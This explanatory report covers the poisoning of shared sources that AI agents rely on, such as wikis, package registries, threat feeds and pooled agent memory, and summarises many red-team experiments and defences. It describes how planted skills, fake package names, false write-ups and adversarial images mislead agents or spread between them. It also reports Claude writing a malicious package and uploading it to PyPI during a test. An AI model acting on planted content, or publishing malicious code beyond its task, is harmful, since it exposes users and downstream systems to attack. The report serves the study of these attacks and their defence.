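# Poisoning of Shared Knowledge Sources That Many AI Agents Rely On

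## What shared sources are and how agents come to depend on them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing software, comparing products or sorting security alerts. Agents get much of what they need from outside sources, such as encyclopedia articles, forum threads, software libraries, lists of known attackers and notes that other agents have saved. Many agents read the same sources, and a good share of those sources accept contributions from strangers. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or malicious content in such a source to mislead or harm those who rely on it. Vandals and spammers have long done this to human readers, but an agent often acts on what it reads with no person watching.

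In 2026 the security firm AIR tested how far one planted item could spread. It wrote a skill, a bundle of instructions that an agent loads and follows with roughly the authority of a request from its user. The skill built landing pages, the simple web pages that advertisements link to, and collected the user's email address. AIR designed it to do nothing more harmful. As The Hacker News (2026) reported, AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace of 156 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The marketplace had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so the new skill appeared under that count although nobody had used it. Every security scanner that AIR tried marked the skill safe. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. They installed it, and their agents followed its instructions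 and sent AIR the users' email addresses.

AIR counted about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The true figure may be much lower, because the count comes only from AIR, which was launching its own managed skill marketplace. AIR didn't have to break into anything, because a maintainer approved a contribution, users saw a familiar sign of quality, and agents followed their instructions.

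### How outside content reaches an agent

A language model takes in text and generates more text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model picks a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads at each step, and the model picks again. Web pages, files and saved notes end up in the same context as the user's request, and the model has to work out what to trust largely from the text itself.

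Often the tool is a search over a retrieval corpus, the collection of documents that a system searches for text to give the model before it answers or acts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe the usual pipeline. A program converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and converts the question in the same way. It then scores every passage by how closely its embedding points in the same direction as the question's. The common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

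sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the vectors for the question and the passage. The few passages with the highest scores go into the context. OmniThink, one of the research agents in the study, cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest for each section of its report. A high score means the passage is about the right subject. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so a confidently stated falsehood on exactly the right subject can outscore a carefully written page that is half about something else.

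Deep-research agents, which write long reports with cited sources, search the live web instead of a fixed corpus. They split a question into many searches, read the results and search again before writing. They sometimes see only a small part of a page. Reddit blocks simple automated downloads, so by default the three open systems that Zhang and colleagues examined saw only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words from a Reddit thread.

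Installing software has more immediate consequences, because it usually means running a stranger's code. A package is a piece of reusable code, and a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) is a public library from which programmers and their agents can install packages with a single command. Agents often learn which package to install from documentation, and website owners now write some documentation specially for them. In 2024, Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a file that describes a site's contents for language models and agents. The convention has caught on, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 such files.

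An agent, or a tool it runs, subscribes to a feed once and then receives new entries automatically. Feeds carry much threat intelligence, the shared information about attackers that defenders use to detect or block them.

Agents also rely on memory, the notes they save for later use. In one trace from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through agents' memory, a malicious instruction that an agent stored in its first session was still at the top of the memory it received before its twentieth. In another trace, a memory search returned 12 facts that did not include the poisoned record, but the system retrieved the record anyway because it also fetched past episodes linked to those facts. These memories were each private to a single agent, but developers have begun to pool agents' memories. Mozilla.ai's *cq*, for example, is a store where agents look up what other agents have learned.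 In a shared store, the same persistence would affect every agent that reads from it.

### Many agents, few pages

An agent that runs dozens of searches can still retrieve the same pages repeatedly, so a planted page may compete with fewer honest ones than the number of searches suggests. Zhang and colleagues found this when they put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents. The topics included how to cancel a Comcast subscription, which antivirus program to buy and where to eat brunch. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. One product-comparison video came up for all 11 questions in its group. Of the 181 user-written pages that recurred for at least one of two agents, STORM and Co-STORM, 37 recurred for both.

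All three agents used the same search engine, which must explain some of the overlap, and the researchers chose topics on which people seek community advice. Hardly any user-written pages recurred when the topic was weight-loss supplements. Among commercial products, 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's equivalent. An agent's dependence on user-written pages therefore seems to vary a lot with its design and the subject, although citations show only part of what a closed system reads.

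Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, says that agents are often rewarded for speed and plausibility, so an agent may stop at the first page that seems to settle the question and never reach an independent one. This habit would make agents rely even more on the same few sources.

### Four kinds of shared source

A shared source, or knowledge commons, is a body of content that many parties can add to and many agents read. The main kinds differ in how directly contributions reach readers.

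| Source | Who can write | Who reviews | How copies spread | How an item is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki (such as Wikipedia) | Almost anyone, on most pages | Volunteers and bots, mostly after the edit is live | Search snippets, mirror sites, bulk downloads, agents' reports | Any editor can undo the edit; copies elsewhere stay |
| Package registry (such as npm or PyPI) | Anyone who opens an account | Automated scans, outside researchers and users, mostly after publication | Installations, often because another package requires this one; mirrors and caches | The registry's staff or the package's owner take it down; installed copies stay |
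| Threat feed | The operator, member organisations or volunteers, depending on the feed | The operator, and in some communities other members | Subscribers' tools download entries automatically and may pass them to other feeds | The operator deletes the entry or lets it expire; each subscriber's tool must then fetch the change |
| Shared agent memory (such as *cq*) | Agents with access propose entries | Other agents confirm entries or flag them as stale; people can review them too | Agents copy entries into their context and their work | Agents or people flag or delete the entry; conclusions that agents already drew from it stay |

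Some collections require a person to approve submissions before publication. In Context Hub, a library of more than 1,000 pieces of documentation for coding agents, a maintainer has to merge each submission before any agent can fetch it. That check may offer little protection. According to the LAP blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, no software screened the text in March 2026, and maintainers merged documentation quickly while proposed security fixes sat unreviewed. Mickey Shmueli, who did the research, develops a competing product.

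Content is hard to withdraw from a shared source. Deleting the original leaves any copies in place, and the operator seldom knows which agents have already acted on a copy.

### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning requires intent. Zhang and colleagues recall that when Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, recommended glue in pizza sauce, the advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had planted the joke for a machine to find. The Reddit group r/poisonai, however, seeded invented news stories on purpose, and DuckDuckGo's chatbot repeated one claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a partly machine-written incident record, describes the case.

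An honest mistake in documentation becomes a security risk when it points to a name that nobody has registered, because an attacker can then claim that name. Researchers checked 8,265 llms.txt and similar files on 6,214 domains and found 120 that pointed to unregistered software packages or web domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Possible reasons include copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned projects, and language models that made the names up. The researchers registered some of the names and put up packages that did nothing except report each installation. Within an hour they received a report from a Fortune 500 company's systems, and a few dozen more followed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the firm behind the experiment as Pandex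 and puts the first installation at four minutes. Pandex also found one case where somebody had already done the same thing with real malware.

Prompt injection puts instructions in text that a model's developers expected to contain only information. Poisoning does not require instructions, since an attacker can plant a false claim that a restaurant is the best in town. Researchers classify these attacks in different ways. *Trojan Horse* (2026) sorts them by whether they reach an agent through its memory, surroundings or tools. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents, separates the poisoning of public knowledge from attacks on an agent's internal memory and from injections in a tool's live output. Google DeepMind's scheme, as The Decoder reports it, classifies attacks by target, with hidden instructions affecting what the agent perceives and doctored documents affecting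 its memory and learning. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, covers planted content that contains false information, malicious instructions or both. The distinction between false claims and instructions matters most to defenders, because a filter that looks for instructions will miss a false claim written in ordinary prose.

Shmueli tested items that contained both a false claim and an instruction. He wrote two integration guides for financial services and served them to Anthropic's coding agent from a local copy of Context Hub, so that nothing reached the public library. Each guide listed a package that did not exist and told the agent to record it as a requirement in the project's guidelines file. The test comprised 240 runs across three Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, added the package in all 80 of its runs and never warned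 the user. Opus, the most capable, never added the package, but in 15 of 40 runs with one of the guides it wrote the requirement into the guidelines file, which any later agent on the project would read. The test setup told the agents to follow the documentation's steps, which probably raised all these rates.

Poisoning of training data happens earlier than poisoning of a shared source, which takes effect when an agent reads the source. The attacker places text where a developer will collect it to train a model. The falsehood then enters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and remains there even if the page is removed. People easily confuse the two. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a BBC reporter who published a page of invented facts about his talent for eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were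 repeating them. Developers do not train and release a model in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by live search, although the title refers to training data. The OECD record on DuckDuckGo gives the cause only as "training or input data", which leaves the matter open. A single page can do both if an agent reads it today and a developer collects it for next year's model.

### Three questions for the evidence

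The danger of poisoning depends on whether the poisoned item gets into the shared source, whether agents believe it, and how many agents it reaches before someone removes it.

Getting in takes two steps, since the source must accept the item and an agent must then retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues keep retrieval apart from what comes after. Their attack succeeds when an agent's report mentions an invented product or business, and they write the chance of that as

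Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]

where E means that the altered page comes back from the search and M that the report mentions the invention. They simulated the altered pages and left the live web alone. With one such page per topic, Co-STORM retrieved it in 60.6% of runs and then mentioned the invention in about half of those, which gives 30.7% overall. The researchers call retrieval the bottleneck. That is right for citations, which followed every single retrieval in Co-STORM, but for mentions the second step was at least as much of an obstacle as the first.

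It is shorthand to say that an agent "believes" a planted claim. Researchers can measure the adoption rate, the share of cases in which an agent's answer or plan depends on the claim. This rate can be low even when there is a lot of planted material. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently pushed. The chatbots did well, although some of the AI summaries in search engines gave more cause for caution. What an agent says may also not match what it does. With one of Shmueli's guides, the middle model, Sonnet, warned about the false package in 19 of 40 runs and added it in 21, and in some runs it did both.

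The answer to the third question depends largely on the exposure window, the time between an item's publication and its removal. The security company Sophos describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude found a document during a test that named a nonexistent Python package, wrote a malicious package to match and uploaded it to the real PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and reached 15 systems outside the test. A first estimate of the harm from any such item would multiply the readers per hour by the hours and by the adoption rate, but the result can be too high or too low. One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner that routinely installs PyPI packages, so the download count overstates the number of real victims. The estimate can be too low if an agent has saved its own conclusion where other agents can read it, because the number of misled agents can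 keep rising after the original is removed.

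## Laboratory tests: when an agent believes a planted document

In a laboratory, researchers can plant a false document in a private copy of a shared source and watch how an agent responds, without misleading anyone. Published adoption rates range from 0 to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in test design, including whether agents had to find the planted document themselves or received it directly, and how much honest evidence, if any, they had to compare it with.

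### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked the simplest kind of system that reads a retrieval corpus, one that searches once and then answers. The attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R, and adds a few texts to the corpus D. Each planted text P has to meet two conditions:

P ∈ Top_k(Q; D)  (retrieval)

LLM(Q; P) = R  (generation)

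P meets the retrieval condition if it is among the k texts that score highest for the question. It meets the generation condition if the model answers R when P is its only context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that leads the model to answer R on its own will probably also do so alongside other texts.

To succeed, a planted text must come up in the search and lead the model to the attacker's answer. In tests, texts that only repeated the question came up in every search, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Texts adapted from a different kind of attack never came up, and the rate was 2%. Texts that met both conditions raised it to 97%, in a test with 100 questions, five planted texts for each, and a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. On two other question sets, with corpora of 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, the rates were 99% and 91%. A large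 corpus gives little protection because the model receives only the few top-ranked texts.

The design favoured the attacker, though. The system read five texts per question and the researchers had planted five, so about 96% of what the model read was false. When they let it read more than five, it also read texts they had not planted, and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. When Zou and colleagues attacked a basic agent that could search several times before answering, the success rates dropped to between 52 and 72%.

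In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies on the security of AI search and research agents. They list three assumptions of work like PoisonedRAG that fail for research agents: the attacker knows the exact question, the attacker has access to the retriever, and there is only one round of search. Zou and colleagues had already dropped the second assumption in one version of their attack, which did about as well. A research agent rewrites its own queries, so an attacker can usually guess only the topic. The agent's many searches may return enough legitimate pages to outnumber one planted page, but they can also increase the harm if the planted page changes what the agent looks for next.

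An agent that retrieves popoisoned content more often does not necessarily act on it more often. In *MemoryDojo*, agents built on the GLM-5.3-Flash model and the Letta memory system retrieved the poison in every later task and acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna in place of GLM, the agents retrieved it in 72% of tasks but acted on it in 46%.

### Why Salesforce's two figures differ

The difference between finding a document and believing it also explains the gap between the two headline figures in Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, a set of tests on search agents. When Salesforce put a planted document straight into the agent's search results, about 80% of answers matched the attacker's exactly. When the agent had to find the document among more than 100,000 clean ones, 22.9% did. The second figure is lower because it includes questions where the agent never saw the document. If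 the agent was equally likely to believe the document once it saw it in both tests, it must have seen it on about 29% of questions (0.229 / 0.80).

Neither figure carries over easily to other agents. Salesforce tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark where the agent must identify something from several obscure clues. The questions are so hard that the larger model got only 21.9% of them right without any poison. On most questions, the agent had no correct answer to weigh against the planted one, which probably raised the 80% figure.

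For the 22.9% figure, Salesforce wrote each planted document knowing the full question, and each document matched every clue in it. A real attacker would rarely know the question that well, so Salesforce also tried planting three documents per question, each supporting one related fact. The rate fell only to 18.5%.

The agents also searched less after encountering a planted document, and reported more confidence in their answers. They mostly looked for support for the document's claim, and often gave the false answer even when they found none. An agent's confidence score is therefore a poor way to detect poisoning, at least in these models.

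### Poisoned Playbooks

Question-answering tests count wrong answers, while *Poisoned Playbooks*, by Park, Choi and Nam, examines what agents do after being misled. It uses security agents that read about a vulnerability and plan how to exploit it. Defenders use such agents to test their own systems, and a misled agent may report that a dangerous vulnerability is harmless.

The agent could search 8,651 write-ups by security researchers explaining how they solved a problem. Its search tool combined keyword search with the embedding search described earlier. Park and colleagues ran the agent mainly on two generations of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The tasks were 11 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles built around a deliberately vulnerable program, and 11 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers spent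 30 to 60 minutes writing a plausible write-up with one central false claim and no instructions to the agent. They then scored, yes or no, whether the agent's plan depended on the false claim.

They delivered the write-ups in two ways. With forced retrieval, they put the planted write-up directly into the agent's context with the challenge's files. Like Salesforce's first test, this checks whether the agent believes the write-up, separately from whether it finds it. With the full pipeline, they added the write-up to a private copy of the collection and let the agent search and use its tools as usual.

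Even when retrieval was forced, agents rejected some of the claims they read, and Opus 4.6 rejected some that Opus 4 had adopted. In the full pipeline, the planted write-up ranked at or near the top in the runs where the attack worked. In the runs where it failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. Retrieval was a much smaller obstacle here than in Salesforce's tests. That isn't surprising, since the collection was less than a tenth of the size and the researchers removed correct write-ups where they needed the planted one to stand alone.

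When an agent adopted a claim, it either dismissed a real vulnerability, pursued a route that did not exist, or stayed with the right vulnerability but followed faulty logic.

### The Verification Boundary

To explain which planted claims agents believed, Park and colleagues classified claims by what an agent could have used to check them, a scheme they call the Verification Boundary. A claim is at level 1 if the files the agent can see are enough to confirm or refute it. It is at level 2 if those files are not enough but what the model learned in training allows a reliable judgement, and at level 3 if neither is enough.

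| Level | What could refute the claim | Example | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, code-verifiable | The files in front of the agent | A claim about the database SQLite that the challenge's own code contradicted | Read the write-up in the full pipeline and rejected it |
| 2, knowledge-verifiable | The model's training | A claim that a safeguard in the scripting engine of Redis, another database, blocks a known attack | An earlier model adopted it; Opus 4.6 rejected it |
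| 3, runtime-dependent | Only outside information, or running the software | A claim about how glibc, a basic Linux library, reads internet addresses in an unusual notation | Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted it |

The real vulnerabilities followed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 had learned a great deal in training about three famous ones, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, and it rejected all three planted claims. Eight others had become public after its training data ended. For seven of these, including holes in SharePoint, OpenSSL and Oracle's E-Business Suite, the planted write-up described a protective mechanism that the agent couldn't check, and Opus 4.6 believed it every time. The eighth was the Redis case, where the model cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts. Better models can evidently move some claims from level 3 to level 2, but not when the relevant fact is neither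 in the files nor in their training.

Park and colleagues argue that the decisive condition is an information monopoly, where the planted item is the only evidence an agent can find on a question. With a full monopoly, agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims. Adoption dropped when there was some competing evidence and fell to zero when that evidence was strong. New vulnerabilities are the worst case, because a stranger's write-up may be the only evidence available in the first hours or days, when an agent most needs outside information.

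The argument is persuasive, but the percentages deserve little weight. The 0% comes from three cases and the 100% from seven. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would extend up to 71% for the first and down to 59% for the second. The sample was not random, because the researchers picked runtime-dependent claims for the recent vulnerabilities. They also assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agent adopted, so "agents always adopt level 3 claims" is partly true by definition.

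In the full pipeline, the agent rejected the planted claim in the SQLite challenge because of the local code, but in a later test of defences the same challenge is listed as runtime-dependent, with 100% adoption. The planted claim may have differed between the tests, or the agent may have examined the code in only one of them. In the latter case, whether a claim counts as checkable depends partly on how diligent the agent is.

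How thoroughly an agent checks claims also matters for level 3. The agents tested all shared one design, and none tried to find out which version of the software was in use or to test the claims by running it. An agent built to do both might refute much of what these agents accepted.

Yes-or-no scoring can also miss answers that move only partway towards the attacker's aim. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured this movement on a scale from 0 to 1 alongside a yes-or-no score. In their most elaborate attack, 15% of the answers that the yes-or-no score counted as failed attacks had still moved by at least 0.3.

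### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten results from a real search with invented pages promoting a product or service. Across six kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted item, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%. Every agent received at least one planted page, as in Salesforce's 80% test, but here the planted pages were mixed with real results, and the questions covered subjects the models already had some information about.

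A model that rarely believes planted pages on one subject may still believe them on another. Chen and colleagues also asked two of the models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, when three planted pages agreed on a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases. It had made few searches in the main test, so it was probably relying on its training, which works for health advice but fails for a product newer than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten cases, but it also rejected OpenClaw or its skills as illegitimate in eight out of ten cases with no planted pages. In smaller tests without planted pages, it did not wrongly reject ordinary developer tools or another agent called Hermes, so its distrust seems specific to OpenClaw.

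Models from mid-2026 remain vulnerable. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for shopping advice. The agents searched a collection of 72,039 real pages plus 770 planted pages about invented brands. The same false claim came in three forms: a bare assertion, a claim inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and a claim with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The table gives the share of answers that were favorable to the invented brand, counting only runs in which the agent had come across that brand. The second figure in each cell is for agents whose prompts included a warning about poisoned evidence.

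| Model | Bare assertion | Inside a guide or review | With apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |

Comparing these results with Chen and colleagues' does not show that Claude got worse between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Bi and colleagues counted even faint praise, such as "worth considering", as a success for the attacker. Also, a small brand that the model has never heard of may well exist, so its training gives it no firm reason to object. A claim about such a brand is close to level 3 of the Verification Boundary.

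Letting a model reason at length before answering helped. It lowered Kimi-K3's rate from 47.8% to 38.1% without the warning, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. Developers have since released stronger models, and these figures may not hold for them.

### Telling agents to check

The simplest defence is verification prompting, an instruction to separate the claims an agent can verify from those it can't. On five runtime-dependent challenges, Park and colleagues found that it cut adoption of the planted claims from 100% to zero or close to it. The agent marked the claims as unverified, set them aside and went back to a plan based on the source code, so the defence worked even though the claims were meant to be ones the agent could not refute.

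So the defence needs a reliable source that the agent can check claims against. When a vulnerability is brand new and no source code is available, an agent that distrusts the only write-up it can find avoids the false answer but still doesn't have the true one. It will also disregard true claims about the same kind of behaviour, because it can't tell them from false ones.

Gains were smaller in other tests. As the table above shows, the warning that Bi and colleagues used helped Kimi-K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. Across all ten models, it raised the share of runs in which the agent searched for and read independent evidence about the invented brand from about 2% to 17%. The warning also made every model's answers somewhat less useful and increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter.

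Agents seem able to spot misleading documents but apparently don't stop to check for them in the middle of a long task. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), one misleading document raised the share of reports with a false conclusion from 0 to 54.7%, averaged over six open-source research agents. Yet when the researchers gave the same documents to models used only to verify them by searching, those models flagged every one. Adding checks before and after the research reduced the false conclusions but didn't eliminate them, which suggests that agents have to check documents while they are still gathering and weighing evidence.

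Some misleading material would pass such a check. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question, such as who was first announced as the winner of an award when the user had asked who officially won. In every combination of model and benchmark, agents sometimes gave the answer to that other question, and their accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Telling GPT-5 mini to keep the exact question in view and to state what each piece of evidence supports cut its rate of these errors from 20.7% to 14.3%.

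Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products, and the agents adopted it as part of their research plan. Across 3,520 test runs in a closed environment, the attacker's product was the top choice in 16 to 28% of reports, while conventional prompt injection had almost no effect. Software that looks for injected instructions failed to stop the attack. Verification prompting lowered the attack's success rate but clearly reduced the quality of the reports.

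### Reading more sources

In multi-source retrieval, the agent fetches several documents and compares them before it acts. Park and colleagues report that this substantially reduced adoption of the planted document where correct write-ups existed, because the agent could compare it with them. Under an information monopoly, only the planted document addresses the question, so a wider search adds only irrelevant pages.

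The defence also assumes that separate pages are independent, which an attacker can exploit by publishing several. In tests by Chen and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash, one planted page led to the attacker's recommendation in 39% of cases, two pages of different kinds in 55%, and three in 77%. Repeating the same page had no such effect, and neither did its place in the ranking. The model gave weight to apparent agreement between different sources, which is sensible when the sources are honest, but it could not detect that one person had written all three pages.

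Bi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Warned agents looked for independent evidence about 17% of the time, whatever form the false claim took. But they endorsed the invented brand in 38.6% of runs when the claim came with apparent support, compared with 28.6% when it was a bare assertion.

Counting sources therefore helps only if someone can tell which ones are independent, and few researchers have tested that. Of the 14 studies in Luo and colleagues' review that evaluated a defence, one, AuthRank, relied on the credibility of the source. Luo and colleagues tried labelling material with its origin. The reports stayed as useful as before, but planting the same bait on several sites bypassed this defence.

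### Attackers who adapt

In most of these tests the attacker writes a document and never learns what happened to it. Park and colleagues list ways a cleverer attacker might respond to their defences, such as flooding a collection with consistent falsehoods, but they did not test any of them. Their results with verification prompting are therefore best read as showing how it performs against an attacker encountering it for the first time.

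Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, built a program that tries out strategies for misleading a search agent, keeps those that work and varies them over three rounds. In each round, they updated the agent's defence by describing the known strategies in its prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the agent either adopted the falsehood or gave up on the question. Despite the updated defence, the evolving attacks succeeded in 60.5 to 64.9% of cases on average across five models, while two fixed attacks succeeded in 18.1 and 37.5%. Filters that look for suspicious keywords or unnatural wording made almost no difference.

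Most of the learning attacker's success came from agents declining to answer. In the last round, with its defence up to date, DeepSeek-V3.2 declined 73 to 78% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, because it could not reconcile the planted document with the honest ones. Counting only cases where the agent believed the planted document, the better of the two fixed attacks did more damage than the learning attacker when neither faced a defence prepared for it.

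Refusing to answer is safer than installing a package or recommending a drug because of a planted document, but it still deprives the user of an answer that the genuine documents contained. A refusal would be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide a fact, such as a company with a safety problem.

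## Models and experiments on spread from one agent to many

A poisoned item can mislead many agents directly, when each of them reads it, or indirectly, when an agent that has read it passes the error on to agents that never saw it. Deleting the item prevents further reads but doesn't stop agents from passing on errors they have already picked up. Predicting the damage therefore requires estimating the two kinds of spread separately.

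### Many agents reading one item

Some invented numbers show how the estimate works. Suppose that 100,000 agents use a wiki and somebody plants a false claim in it. During the exposure window, 2% of the agents ask a question to which the claim is relevant. Of those 2,000 agents, 60% retrieve the planted item, and half of the 1,200 that retrieve it adopt it:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 600

The item misleads 600 agents. Halving any one factor halves that number, so removing the item twice as fast, making the search return it half as often, or making the agents half as likely to believe it would help about equally. The last factor is probably the hardest to estimate, because laboratory adoption rates vary widely.

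An average of 600 can also hide a lot of variation. Agents that run on the same model and read the same page will tend to reach the same conclusion, so a typical planted claim may fool either all 1,200 agents or none of them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which treats agent failures as an epidemic, lists shared prompts and model versions among the factors that can make failures cluster.

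### Misled agents that mislead others

Agents pass errors on through write-back, which means saving their own conclusions to a place from which other agents read. Suppose that each misled agent misleads 0.5 others on average. The first 600 agents mislead 300 more, those mislead 150, and so on. The total tends to

600 + 300 + 150 + … = 600 / (1 − 0.5) = 1,200

Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases per case the reproduction number, R. If R is below 1, the total number of misled agents is the number misled at first divided by (1 − R). This total rises steeply as R approaches 1. If 600 agents are misled at first, raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 300 to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 3,000. If R is 1 or more, the number of misled agents grows until something stops it, such as a clean-up or a shortage of agents left to mislead.

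Testing a single agent can't measure R, because R also depends on how many other agents read what the misled agent writes. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about one-step benchmarks and treats R as something to estimate for each deployment.

### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an early and much-cited model of this kind of spread. It simulates chats between agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads both images and text. The poison was a specially altered image. An agent with the image in its memory would retrieve it, produce a harmful message and send the image to its chat partner, which then saved it.

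In each round the agents paired off at random, with one asking a question and the other answering. Only the asker could infect its partner. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that an infected asker infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a pair consists of an infected asker and a clean partner. It is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The last term subtracts the agents that recover. When c is small, each infected agent infects about β/2 others per round, so the infection grows if β > 2γ and dies out otherwise. If it grows, c levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents end up infected, but a recovery rate of 0.4 or more would end the outbreak.

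Gu and colleagues concluded from this threshold that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ will eventually clear the infection, but they did not have a practical defence that did so. The equation also implies that having more agents offers little protection, because the number of rounds the infection needs to spread through them grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

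The paper's main result is that almost all of a million simulated agents were producing harmful messages within about 30 rounds. It describes this as the result of infecting a single agent, and the researchers did start with one agent in groups of 256 and 1,024. In the million-agent run, however, they put the image into 1,024 agents at the start to save computing time. By their own formula, starting from one agent would have added at least about 14 rounds, which would delay the spread but not change the conclusion.

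The other assumptions matter more for shared sources. Any agent could meet any other, and the rates in the equation stayed constant. All the agents ran on the same model, except in one test that used two models, and the researchers had tuned the image for both. Each agent kept only its last ten images by default, so the poisoned one eventually dropped out and the agent recovered, whereas many of today's agents keep notes indefinitely.

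The simulation also had no shared source. A poisoned page that stays up can mislead agents again after they have recovered, which removes the threshold. Suppose that in each round 1% of clean agents read and believe such a page, 10% of misled agents recover, and no agent misleads another. The share of misled agents still settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, and stays there until somebody removes the page.

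### Chains and small groups

Equations like these require a value for how often one agent's error becomes another's. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured this rate in a chain of three agents. An attacker tried to talk a worker out of the right answer to a question about a short text. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that turns other agents' reports into a final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attacker's arguments nor the text.

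With honest workers, the five aggregator models made no errors in 780 cases. With corrupted workers, they gave the wrong answer in 94.7 to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model. In 751 of the 757 cases where the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the original text, errors fell to 0 of 780, although the workers were as wrong as before.

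The high figure is less surprising given the experiment's design. The texts were about invented people and places, so training had given the aggregators no information about them, and each aggregator had only one report to use. In terms of the Verification Boundary, they could check the claim against neither files nor prior knowledge, so they could hardly have answered differently. The experiment mainly shows that a model's own resistance to manipulation does not help once a summary has replaced the evidence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were rarely manipulated themselves, but they passed the error on as readily as the other models.

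Wang and Mannby also tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can hand part of a job to a sub-agent running on a cheaper model. In one test with Claude Code, the agents searched a store of 35 files that contained the true record and five forged ones. Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it had to send the smaller Haiku 4.5 to read them. It never gave the forged answer when the reader was a second copy of Opus 5.

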